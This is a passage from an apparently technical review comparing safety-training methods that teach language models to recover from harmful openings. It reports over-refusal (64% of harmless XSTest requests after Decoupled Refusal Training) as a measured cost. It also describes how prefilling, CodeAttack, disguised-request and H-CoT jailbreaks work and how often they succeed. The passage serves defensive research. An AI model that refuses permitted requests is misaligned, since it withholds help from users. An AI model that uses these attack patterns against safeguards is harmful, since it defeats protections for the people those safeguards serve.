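Finding rare failures also takes a lot of sampling. For 2,455 of the 7,500 problems, 128 attempts produced no wrong solution. If a model opens harmfully on a prompt 0.1% of the time, 128 samples have only a 12% chance of including a harmful opening.

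### Openings from the model itself

Self-ReSET gathers openings during training, in a loop.

1. The model writes sixteen responses to each ordinary prompt.
2. A guard model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, reads the reasoning and labels every token according to whether the text up to that point is safe.
3. If two consecutive tokens get an unsafe or doubtful label, the method cuts the reasoning at the first such token and stores the prompt and the text up to the cut.
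4. The next training steps start from stored openings for as long as there are any, and from ordinary prompts otherwise.
5. A second guard model scores each final answer 1 or 0, and DAPO updates the model on the new tokens.

The store, called a replay buffer, holds up to 256 openings. When it is full, each new opening replaces the oldest, which keeps the stored openings close to what the current model writes. The method does not store openings from rollouts that began from the buffer, so errors don't compound. For a harmless request, the model is rewarded only if its answer is safe and not a refusal.

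This method is closer to DAgger than RECAP is, because it starts from states the learner itself reached. Unlike DAgger, though, its buffer discards old states, and it has no labels for what the model should have written next.

Zhang and colleagues compared Self-ReSET with their reproduction of RECAP. They measured recovery from unsafe reasoning that each model had produced in response to WildJailbreak prompts.

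| Model and method | WildJailbreak | Fortress | Recovery after 50 tokens | Recovery after 500 tokens | Recovery after all the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based DeepSeek, RECAP | 74.9% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 19.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-based DeepSeek, Self-ReSET | 91.3% | 82.4% | 74.8% | 45.0% | 39.7% |
| Llama-based DeepSeek, RECAP | 93.0% | 81.5% | 72.4% | 45.5% | 40.7% |
| Llama-based DeepSeek, Self-ReSET | 94.6% | 87.7% | 82.1% | 65.0% | 63.4% |
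| Qwen3-8B, RECAP | 80.2% | 62.5% | 60.4% | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-ReSET | 95.1% | 77.2% | 87.7% | 83.0% | 81.1% |

Self-ReSET did better in every column. Qwen3-8B's recovery rate barely fell as the supplied reasoning grew longer, even though Self-ReSET's training openings end where the reasoning first turns unsafe. The two DeepSeek models' rates still dropped considerably with longer reasoning. None of the three models became much more likely to refuse harmless requests, and each answered at least 96% of XSTest.

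The largest relative gain came on H-CoT, the attack that hides its harmful purpose in benign-looking reasoning. The Qwen-based model gave safe answers 23.5% of the time after Self-ReSET and 2.0% after RECAP. For the Llama-based model, the figures were 37% and 10.5%. Training on a model's own errors therefore also helped with some openings the model would not have written. Even the better of the two models still failed on 63% of these attacks.

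### Borrowed or self-generated openings

Zhang and colleagues argue that self-generated openings are better because a fixed set covers only some of the ways a model can go wrong, and resembles the model's own writing less as training changes the model. They also argue that borrowed openings help less as models reason better, citing the results for Qwen3-8B, the strongest reasoner of the three models. On WildJailbreak, RECAP scored 4.4 points higher than plain DAPO with the Qwen-based DeepSeek model and 5.2 points higher with the Llama-based one, but 2.6 points lower with Qwen3-8B. On openings of 100 tokens or more, Qwen3-8B recovered no more often after RECAP than after plain DAPO.

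The source of the harmful openings in the RECAP reproduction weakens the first argument. They came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is also the Qwen-based DeepSeek model in the comparison, so RECAP trained that model on openings it had written itself beforehand. Yet its recovery rate after 50 tokens was only 38.9% with RECAP, compared with 31.3% with plain DAPO and 74.8% with Self-ReSET. The Llama-based model, which trained on another model's openings, gained more from RECAP, recovering 72.4% of the time compared with 52.8% with plain DAPO.

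The source of the openings therefore can't account for most of Self-ReSET's lead on that model. Self-ReSET also replaces its openings throughout training, cuts them where the reasoning turns unsafe and uses them whenever the buffer has any, and any of these could explain the lead. The mathematics experiments provide some evidence that replacing the openings helps. When the model stopped improving with a fixed set of wrong solutions, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues collected new ones from the updated model, and its accuracy rose again.

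The claim about stronger models also conflicts with what Peng and colleagues found. They trained Qwen3-4B with openings from either DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-7B or Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from another family. Before this training, Qwen3-4B was as safe on StrongREJECT as Qwen3-8B, at 95.2%.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | StrongREJECT, prefilled | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
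| Plain DAPO | 80.2% | 80.7% | 74.5% | 72.1% |
| RECAP, openings from Qwen-7B | 99.7% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| RECAP, openings from Llama-3.2-1B | 99.7% | 89.9% | 84.0% | 91.2% |

Borrowed openings helped this model a great deal, and the family they came from made little difference. The two studies used different prompts, judges and rewards. Zhang and colleagues gave RECAP a reward of 0 or 1, while Peng and colleagues normally used a continuous safety score. When Peng and colleagues tried a 0-or-1 reward on their Llama model, RECAP's score on WildJailbreak fell from 88.8% to 82.2%. That was still 9 points above plain DAPO, so the reward probably explains only part of the disagreement between the studies.

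Self-generated openings have a different weakness. The buffer fills only while the model still makes mistakes. If half the responses to harmful requests turn unsafe, a single step on ordinary prompts can fill the buffer with 256 openings. If the method uses 64 openings per step and removes each one after use, that is enough for the next four steps. If 1% of responses turn unsafe, a step on ordinary prompts adds about five openings. At 0.1%, the buffer gains on average one opening every two such steps.

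Replay still gives the model much more practice per mistake than plain reinforcement learning does, because the model makes sixteen new attempts from every stored opening. If the model made mistakes in 0.1% of rollouts, the 24,000 ordinary rollouts on harmful prompts in one pass would supply 24 openings and 384 attempts at recovery. But once the model stops making mistakes on its training prompts, it gets no more practice. RECAP avoids this problem because its openings don't depend on the model's behavior. A developer could refill an empty buffer with borrowed openings, but neither study tried this.

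The shortage may not be serious for a model that is only moderately safe, such as Qwen3-8B. Before training, Qwen3-8B complied with fewer direct requests than the two DeepSeek models. The training prompts were direct requests, so it probably filled its buffer more slowly, but it still ended with the highest recovery rates of the three. The shortage would be a bigger problem for a production model that almost never complies with its training prompts.

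### Reliance on the guard model

Self-ReSET can train a model to recover only from reasoning that the method's guard model flags as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues tested the guard on 2,935 pieces of reasoning from WildJailbreak prompts, using GPT-4o's labels as the reference. Of the pieces the guard flagged, GPT-4o labeled 94.2% unsafe and the other 104 safe. The guard failed to flag 904 pieces that GPT-4o labeled unsafe.

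These figures imply about 1,690 correct detections, so the guard detected about 65% of the unsafe reasoning. The misses matter most if they share a pattern, because the model would then get no practice at recovering from that kind of reasoning. Qwen3Guard models also supplied the reward, and models from one family may miss the same kinds of unsafe content. Zhang and colleagues used a different judge, LlamaGuard-3, for the final evaluation.

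The high precision also owes a lot to the sample, since about 88% of the pieces were unsafe. The guard raised a false alarm on roughly 30% of the safe ones. If both rates stayed the same but only 5% of the reasoning were unsafe, just one flag in ten would be correct:

(0.05 × 0.65) / (0.05 × 0.65 + 0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 0.10

The safe pieces in this sample came from adversarial prompts and were probably harder to judge than most, so the real figure should be better. Still, the buffer will hold a growing share of harmless reasoning as the model improves. Harmless openings mostly waste computation, because all sixteen rollouts tend to end safely and DAPO then discards the group.

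RECAP also uses a classifier to choose its openings, but only once, before training, when a developer can still inspect them. Both methods depend on a classifier for the reward.

### Models, judges and tests

Each team tested its method on openings that resembled its own training data. Peng and colleagues trained on reasoning from one DeepSeek-distilled model and mainly tested on reasoning from a smaller one. Zhang and colleagues trained each model on its own errors and measured recovery on errors it had made before training. They also compared their method, Self-ReSET, with Peng and colleagues' RECAP, whose code was not yet public, so they rebuilt it from its description. They trained RECAP for six passes over the prompts and Self-ReSET for three, which suggests that RECAP's worse results were not due to too little training. Peng and colleagues have since published their code, so other researchers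 can now run a direct comparison.

The gains don't seem to come from a lenient judge. Three human annotators rated 250 responses from RECAP's evaluation and found 92.8% of them safe, compared with 82.0% for plain DAPO. The gap was nearly the same with two automated judges other than GPT-4o.

Both teams trained models with at most 14 billion parameters, and most of these models complied with many harmful requests before training. The results are therefore weak evidence about large models that already refuse almost all harmful requests. Both teams also placed the harmful openings in the model's reasoning, so it is unknown whether this training would protect a model whose final answer begins harmfully.

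Both methods also need the model to recover at least sometimes, because DAPO discards any group in which all sixteen rollouts fail. Before training, Qwen3-8B recovered from 7.5% of openings when it continued from the first 50 tokens of unsafe reasoning, and from 2.8% when it continued from all of it. If every opening had the same recovery rate, 71% of groups would contain at least one recovery with the 50-token openings and 37% with the full ones, which is a good reason to cut the text early. On H-CoT, the two untrained DeepSeek models gave no safe answers, so rollouts that started from that reasoning would have produced almost nothing to reinforce.

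## Having an expert correct the model's bad states

Starting rollouts from harmful openings puts a model in the states where it needs practice, but a reward can only reinforce a recovery that the model writes itself. DAgger also trains the model in states where it needs practice, but has an expert supply the right action in each one. In safety training, the expert can be a person, a better model or a copy of the same model with extra instructions. The expert's label can be a complete refusal, a single word or a set of probabilities for the next token.

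### One opening, with a reward and with a label

Suppose a model recovers from a particular harmful opening once in 1,000 samples. A group of sixteen rollouts from that opening then has only a 1.6% chance of containing a recovery. In the other groups, every rollout fails, and when they all earn the same reward, GRPO provides no training signal.

An expert can write a refusal for the same opening on the first request, and the model can train on it immediately. At this recovery rate, the average gradient on the recovery logit is about 0.001 per rollout from the reward, compared with 0.999 from a written refusal. GRPO narrows the gap because a single recovery in a group of sixteen gets an advantage of 3.75, but the gradient from the written refusal is still about 270 times larger on average.

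This advantage shrinks as the model improves. At a recovery rate of 5%, more than half of the groups contain a recovery, so a developer could use labels to make recovery more common and then switch to rewards. With rewards, the developer can also give credit for any safe continuation and check that the finished answer stayed safe, while a written label trains the model toward one particular wording.

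### Corrections written in advance

The simplest way to supply labels is to write them before training. Qi and colleagues did this with 256 recovery examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. During training, they put the first k tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal. Half the time k was 0, which gave an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The refusal could therefore interrupt the harmful answer mid-sentence.

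To preserve the model's other behavior, they added harmless requests with the answers that the original model had given. The full loss was

0.2 · (average of −log π(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens)) + 0.8 · (average of −log π(original answer | harmless request))

The table shows how often attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded before and after this training.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
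| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Unusual sampling settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training raised the model's recovery rate after forty harmful tokens from 43% to more than 95%. It also helped when an attack led the model to write the harmful opening itself, although one such attack, GCG, still succeeded fairly often. The model's general usefulness fell only slightly. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, a judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the training.

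Qi and colleagues tested prefilling only at depths covered by the training examples. They found that fine-tuning the model on harmful data could still undo its safety training. They noted a connection between recovery examples and the need for exploration in reinforcement learning, but left it to future work.

Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, supply labels at many more positions. They first tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 800 prompts from six kinds of attack. It refused within the first five tokens 478 times and after that only twice. Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training, adds two losses:

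−log P(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens) − Σ_t log P("sorry" | request, harmful tokens before position t)

The first resembles the loss on recovery examples, except that k can be any length up to that of the whole harmful answer. The second trains the model to write "sorry" at every position in the harmful answer, so an answer of 200 tokens supplies 200 labels. Training on this one word can be enough because models usually finish a refusal once they have begun it. As in RECAP, the loss excludes the harmful tokens.

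The training data contained 3,000 harmful requests. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the refusals, and a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave wrote the harmful answers. The table shows attack success against Llama-3-70B. The first column covers CodeAttack, which hides the request in a code-completion task. The second covers four attacks, including CodeAttack, that need access only to the prompt. The attacks in the last column exploit greater access to the model.

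| Safety training | CodeAttack | Average of four prompt attacks | Average of two attacks with greater access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0% | 63.6% | 84.5% |
| Refusals after a random harmful opening | 88.0% | 55.8% | 30.5% |
| "Sorry" at every harmful position | 28.0% | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| Both | 21.5% | 11.8% | 3.0% |

In CodeAttack, the harmful request emerges only after the model has completed some of the code. Training on refusals after a random opening didn't help against it, but training on labels at every position did. DPO on the same safe and harmful answers didn't help either, which suggests that including harmful answers in the training data isn't enough. The combined method barely changed the average score on three helpfulness tests, which was 81.4 compared with 81.9 after ordinary safety training.

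An abrupt refusal does little good if it comes after the harmful instructions, so Yuan and colleagues also counted answers that gave any harmful step before refusing. They found that the model almost always refused before giving one.

*SafeRI* (2026), a later method for models that read both images and text, places the correction more carefully. It cuts an unsafe answer just before the first clearly risky token, then adds a short transition, such as "I should stop here", and a safe continuation. The resulting example reads more naturally than one with a refusal in the middle of a sentence, but the model doesn't practice stopping after it has written something risky.

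Recovery examples and Decoupled Refusal Training supply labels, but their states come from a fixed set of harmful answers, not from the learner's current behavior. Yuan and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter model to recover from harmful answers written by an 8-billion-parameter model. Like RECAP's borrowed openings, these answers remain available as the learner becomes safer, but they may omit mistakes that it makes.

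### A teacher that labels the learner's states

In their study of DAgger in software agents, Li and colleagues had a student and a stronger teacher work on the same task. At each turn, the teacher acted with probability β, which fell toward zero during training, and the student acted otherwise. Whichever one acted, the teacher supplied the action it would have taken, and the student trained on it.

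They also tried a variant in which the student does the first part of the task and the teacher finishes it. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same family. The table shows what share of 466 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified each student solved.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
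| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed at each turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The gap between GRPO and the other methods shows how much a teacher can help when success is rare. The untrained 4B student submitted a solution for only about half the problems. GRPO barely changed that share, while SFT raised it to 97.6%. The comparison is uneven because GRPO used 293 training problems and the other methods drew on 2,338.

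DAgger's lead over on-policy distillation is less certain. The leads were 3.9 and 3.6 points, and chance would typically shift the gap between two such scores by nearly 3 points. But DAgger also led for both students on a separate set of 100 problems. Another measurement supports the explanation that DAgger works because its training data cover the states the student itself reaches. In states that the 4B student reached, its divergence from the teacher stayed low under DAgger, while under SFT it fell at first and then rose as training continued.

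Li and colleagues didn't study safety, and their design, applied unchanged to single responses, wouldn't teach recovery. Each action is a whole turn, so in a conversation with one request and one response, the only state is the prompt. The teacher would write a complete refusal, as in ordinary SFT. To teach recovery, the teacher would have to label individual tokens or sentences within the student's response.

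Mixing the two models would also give the student less practice at recovering. In software tasks, the teacher's turns keep a weak student from getting stuck before it reaches useful states. In safety training, a teacher that took over would usually refuse, which would end the harmful opening. If the teacher wrote each token with probability 0.1, the student would write twenty tokens in a row only 12% of the time. The variant in which the student starts and the teacher finishes fits this problem better. If the teacher took over in the middle of a response, this variant would produce recovery examples that begin with the student's own mistakes.

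### A copy of the model as the expert

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to DAgger within a single response. In its method, OPSA, the student answers each prompt by itself, and a frozen copy of the original model acts as the teacher. For a harmful request, the teacher also gets an instruction that identifies the request as harmful and requires a refusal. For a harmless request, the teacher gets an instruction to help.

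The teacher reads the student's response and gives its own next-token probabilities at every position. In its basic form, the loss for one response y to a request q is

Σ_t KL( p_teacher(· | instruction, q, y_<t) ‖ p_student(· | q, y_<t) )

The teacher therefore labels every state the student produces. At first, many of these states contain harmful openings. Before training, Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful answers to 83.2% of HarmBench requests and Qwen3-8B to 35.7%. These rates fell to 4.4% and 1.8% after training, so harmful openings also become rare under OPSA as training succeeds.

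The labels are much stronger at the start of a response. Fu and colleagues took 500 responses by Qwen3-0.6B to harmful prompts and measured how far the instructed teacher diverged from the untrained student at each position. The divergence was highest in the first ten tokens and declined after about thirty. It was especially large for words such as "Sure" and "Here", which often begin a compliant answer.

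The divergence probably falls because the teacher has the same weakness as the student. The instruction makes the teacher refuse at the first token, but after thirty tokens of compliance, the teacher may assign nearly the same probability to continuing the answer as the student does. If the teacher still gave refusal a high probability and the student didn't, the divergence would remain high.

Suppose, for illustration, that at the first token the teacher refuses with probability 0.95 and the student with probability 0.20. The gradient for the student's refusal logit is the difference, 0.75. Thirty tokens into a harmful answer, the teacher might recover with probability 0.05 and the student with probability 0.01, which gives a gradient of 0.04. Even a student that copied this teacher perfectly would recover there only 5% of the time. Training the student on a written refusal at the same position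 would give a gradient of 0.99.

OPSA nevertheless did well when the researchers prefilled the model's reasoning. They compared OPSA with *ThinkSafe* (2026), which also uses the model as its own teacher but trains off-policy. *ThinkSafe* notes that sampling directly may produce few acceptable refusals to harmful requests. Its method therefore instructs the model to refuse, keeps the responses that a classifier accepts, and fine-tunes the model on them without the instruction. The table gives the average success rate of the prefilling attack.

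| Model | Before training | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2% | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-distilled, 1.5B | 53.2% | 14.3% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-distilled, 8B | 26.6% | 8.2% | 0.4% |

OPSA beat ThinkSafe on every model, but ThinkSafe had already removed most of the weakness by training on refusals that follow directly from the prompt. The attack was a single nine-word sentence agreeing to help, well within the range where OPSA's labels are strong. The judge also evaluated only the final answer, so a model could pass by refusing after it had finished reasoning. The test shows that OPSA protects against short openings, but it provides little evidence about recovery after hundreds of harmful tokens.

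The results on other attacks were mixed. OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models under PAIR, the attack that keeps rewriting the request.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, give the teacher a clearer request instead of an instruction. The student sees a harmful request in disguise, for example as part of a film script, and writes a response. A frozen copy of the original model sees the direct request, which it would normally refuse, and scores each token of the student's response. The quantity to minimize at each token is

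δ_t = log p_student(y_t | disguised request, y_<t) − log p_teacher(y_t | direct request, y_<t)

A token gets a high penalty if the student assigns it a much higher probability than the teacher does. Before training, the student gave harmful answers to the disguised requests in the test set 32% to 38% of the time, so its rollouts probably included harmful openings, at least early in training. The teacher scores every position, but as in OPSA, it may become more likely to comply once the student has written part of a harmful answer.

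The score is closer to a reward for each token than to DAgger's label, because it covers only the token that the student sampled. Suppose that after some opening the student recovers with probability r and the teacher with probability q. The average gradient for the student's recovery logit has size

r(1 − r) · |ln(r/(1 − r)) − ln(q/(1 − q))|

With r = 0.001 and q = 0.5, this gradient is about 0.007, so this training can also be slow when the student almost never samples a recovery, even if the teacher would often recover. If the student instead trained on all of the teacher's probabilities, as in the loss given for OPSA, the gradient would be q − r, or about 0.5. In its main experiments, OPSA averages the two kinds of divergence and so keeps about half of the larger gradient.

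Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests and their disguised versions. On 100 new requests, the attack success rate fell to 0% or 1% for each model. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's refusals did about as well, with rates between 0% and 4%.

The difference was larger against an attack model that was trained separately against each version. Its attacks succeeded on 0% of requests to the on-policy version of Qwen3-4B and 1% for Qwen3-8B, compared with about 12% and 4% for the SFT versions. The paper gives conflicting averages for SFT, so the size of the average advantage is uncertain. On gpt-oss-20b, the two methods defended about equally well, but SFT reduced the model's accuracy to single digits on three tests of general ability, while on-policy training preserved much more of it.

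None of these jailbreak tests used prefilling. They show that training on the student's own responses can improve resistance to disguised requests, but the improvement may come from avoiding harmful openings, recovering from them, or both.

The same procedure can teach responses other than refusal. In another experiment, the teacher's prompt contained a relevant safety fact and an instruction to include it in a helpful answer. The student learned to mention such facts without having them in its own prompt. A similar teacher could label openings where adding a warning would be safer than stopping.

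### States and labels compared

The next table compares the methods by who writes the text before each trained position, what trains the model at that position, and whether training includes harmful openings.

| Method | Source of states | Source of labels or other signal | Harmful openings in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on refusals | The prompt and the written refusal | The written refusal | None |
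| Plain reinforcement learning | The model | A reward for the finished answer | While the model still writes them |
| RECAP, from Peng and colleagues | A weaker model, then the model itself | A reward for the finished answer | Supplied for half of the harmful prompts |
| Self-ReSET, from Zhang and colleagues | The model, including its stored mistakes | A reward for the finished answer | While the model still writes them |
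| Recovery examples, from Qi and colleagues | A fixed set of harmful answers | A written refusal after a random number of tokens | In about half of the safety examples |
| Decoupled Refusal Training | Another model's harmful answers | A written refusal, and "sorry" at every position | In nearly all the safety examples |
| *SafeRI* | Unsafe answers, cut before the risky part | A written transition and safe continuation | Up to the first risky token |
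| *ThinkSafe* | The prompt and the model's instructed refusal | The same refusal | None, if filtering works |
| DAgger for software agents | The student and the teacher | The teacher's action at every turn | Not a safety task |
| OPSA | The model | An instructed copy's probabilities at every token | While the model still writes them |
| On-policy consistency training | The model, given a disguised request | A copy's score for each token, given the direct request | While the model still writes them |

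Of the safety methods, only OPSA trains on the model's own states with an expert's full label at each one, and its labels are weakest deep in a response. The methods that provide reliable refusals at those depths use a fixed set of harmful answers. A developer could combine the two approaches by storing the model's own harmful openings, as Self-ReSET does, and attaching a written refusal to each. This would be closer to DAgger than any of the safety methods in the table, though the model would still produce fewer new harmful openings as it became safer.

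### Unreliable experts, over-refusal and remaining leaks

A model that answers safely when it starts from the prompt may be a poor expert when it has to continue from another model's mistake. In Peng and colleagues' tests, a 32-billion-parameter model answered safely only 35.1% of the time when continuing from a weaker model's reasoning. If it were the expert in those states, about 65% of its continuations would teach the student to finish a harmful answer.

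Such an expert would not meet DAgger's recoverability condition. Qi and colleagues avoid the problem by attaching refusals to harmful openings whether or not a model would have recovered from them. A developer who wants more natural corrections could have an expert write several continuations and keep only those that a classifier accepts. The classifier can also make mistakes.

Fu and colleagues test their teacher before using it by measuring the share of harmful requests for which an instruction changes the original model's answer from unsafe to safe. For Qwen3-0.6B, a weak instruction did this for 11% of requests and a strong one for 77.5%. After training on a small set of prompts, the student's harmful answers on HarmBench averaged 73.0% with the weak instruction and 5.1% with the strong one. So the quality of the teacher matters a great deal, even when the student supplies the states.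 But the test of the teacher starts every answer from the prompt. Repeating it after harmful openings of various lengths would show how far into a response the teacher's labels remain useful.

Labels can also teach a model to refuse too much. After Decoupled Refusal Training, the model refused 64.0% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 18.8% after ordinary safety training. Adding 200 borderline examples to the training data reduced this to 18.0%, but average attack success rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. Yuan and colleagues took the added examples from XSTest and tested on the rest of it, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of harmless request.

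OPSA includes harmless prompts from the start, with a teacher instructed to help. Averaged over its five models and two benchmarks, the trained models refused 7% of harmless requests, compared with 10% after ThinkSafe and less than 1% before training. Some increases were much larger than the average. On one benchmark, Qwen3-1.7B refused no harmless requests before training and 20.8% after OPSA, compared with 7.6% after ThinkSafe.

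On-policy labels also require more computation than a fixed dataset. Han and colleagues point out that each training step needs new responses from the student and a pass through the teacher for each response. SFT can reuse its examples once someone has written them.

Even with reliable labels, training may make a refusal the most likely continuation but leave the model able to produce a harmful one. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, a 2026 paper, reports that a stronger form of prefilling attack can still extract harmful content from open-weight models trained on recovery examples. A high recovery rate under ordinary sampling therefore gives less assurance for an open-weight model, whose users control how it generates text, than for a model behind an interface that limits that control.
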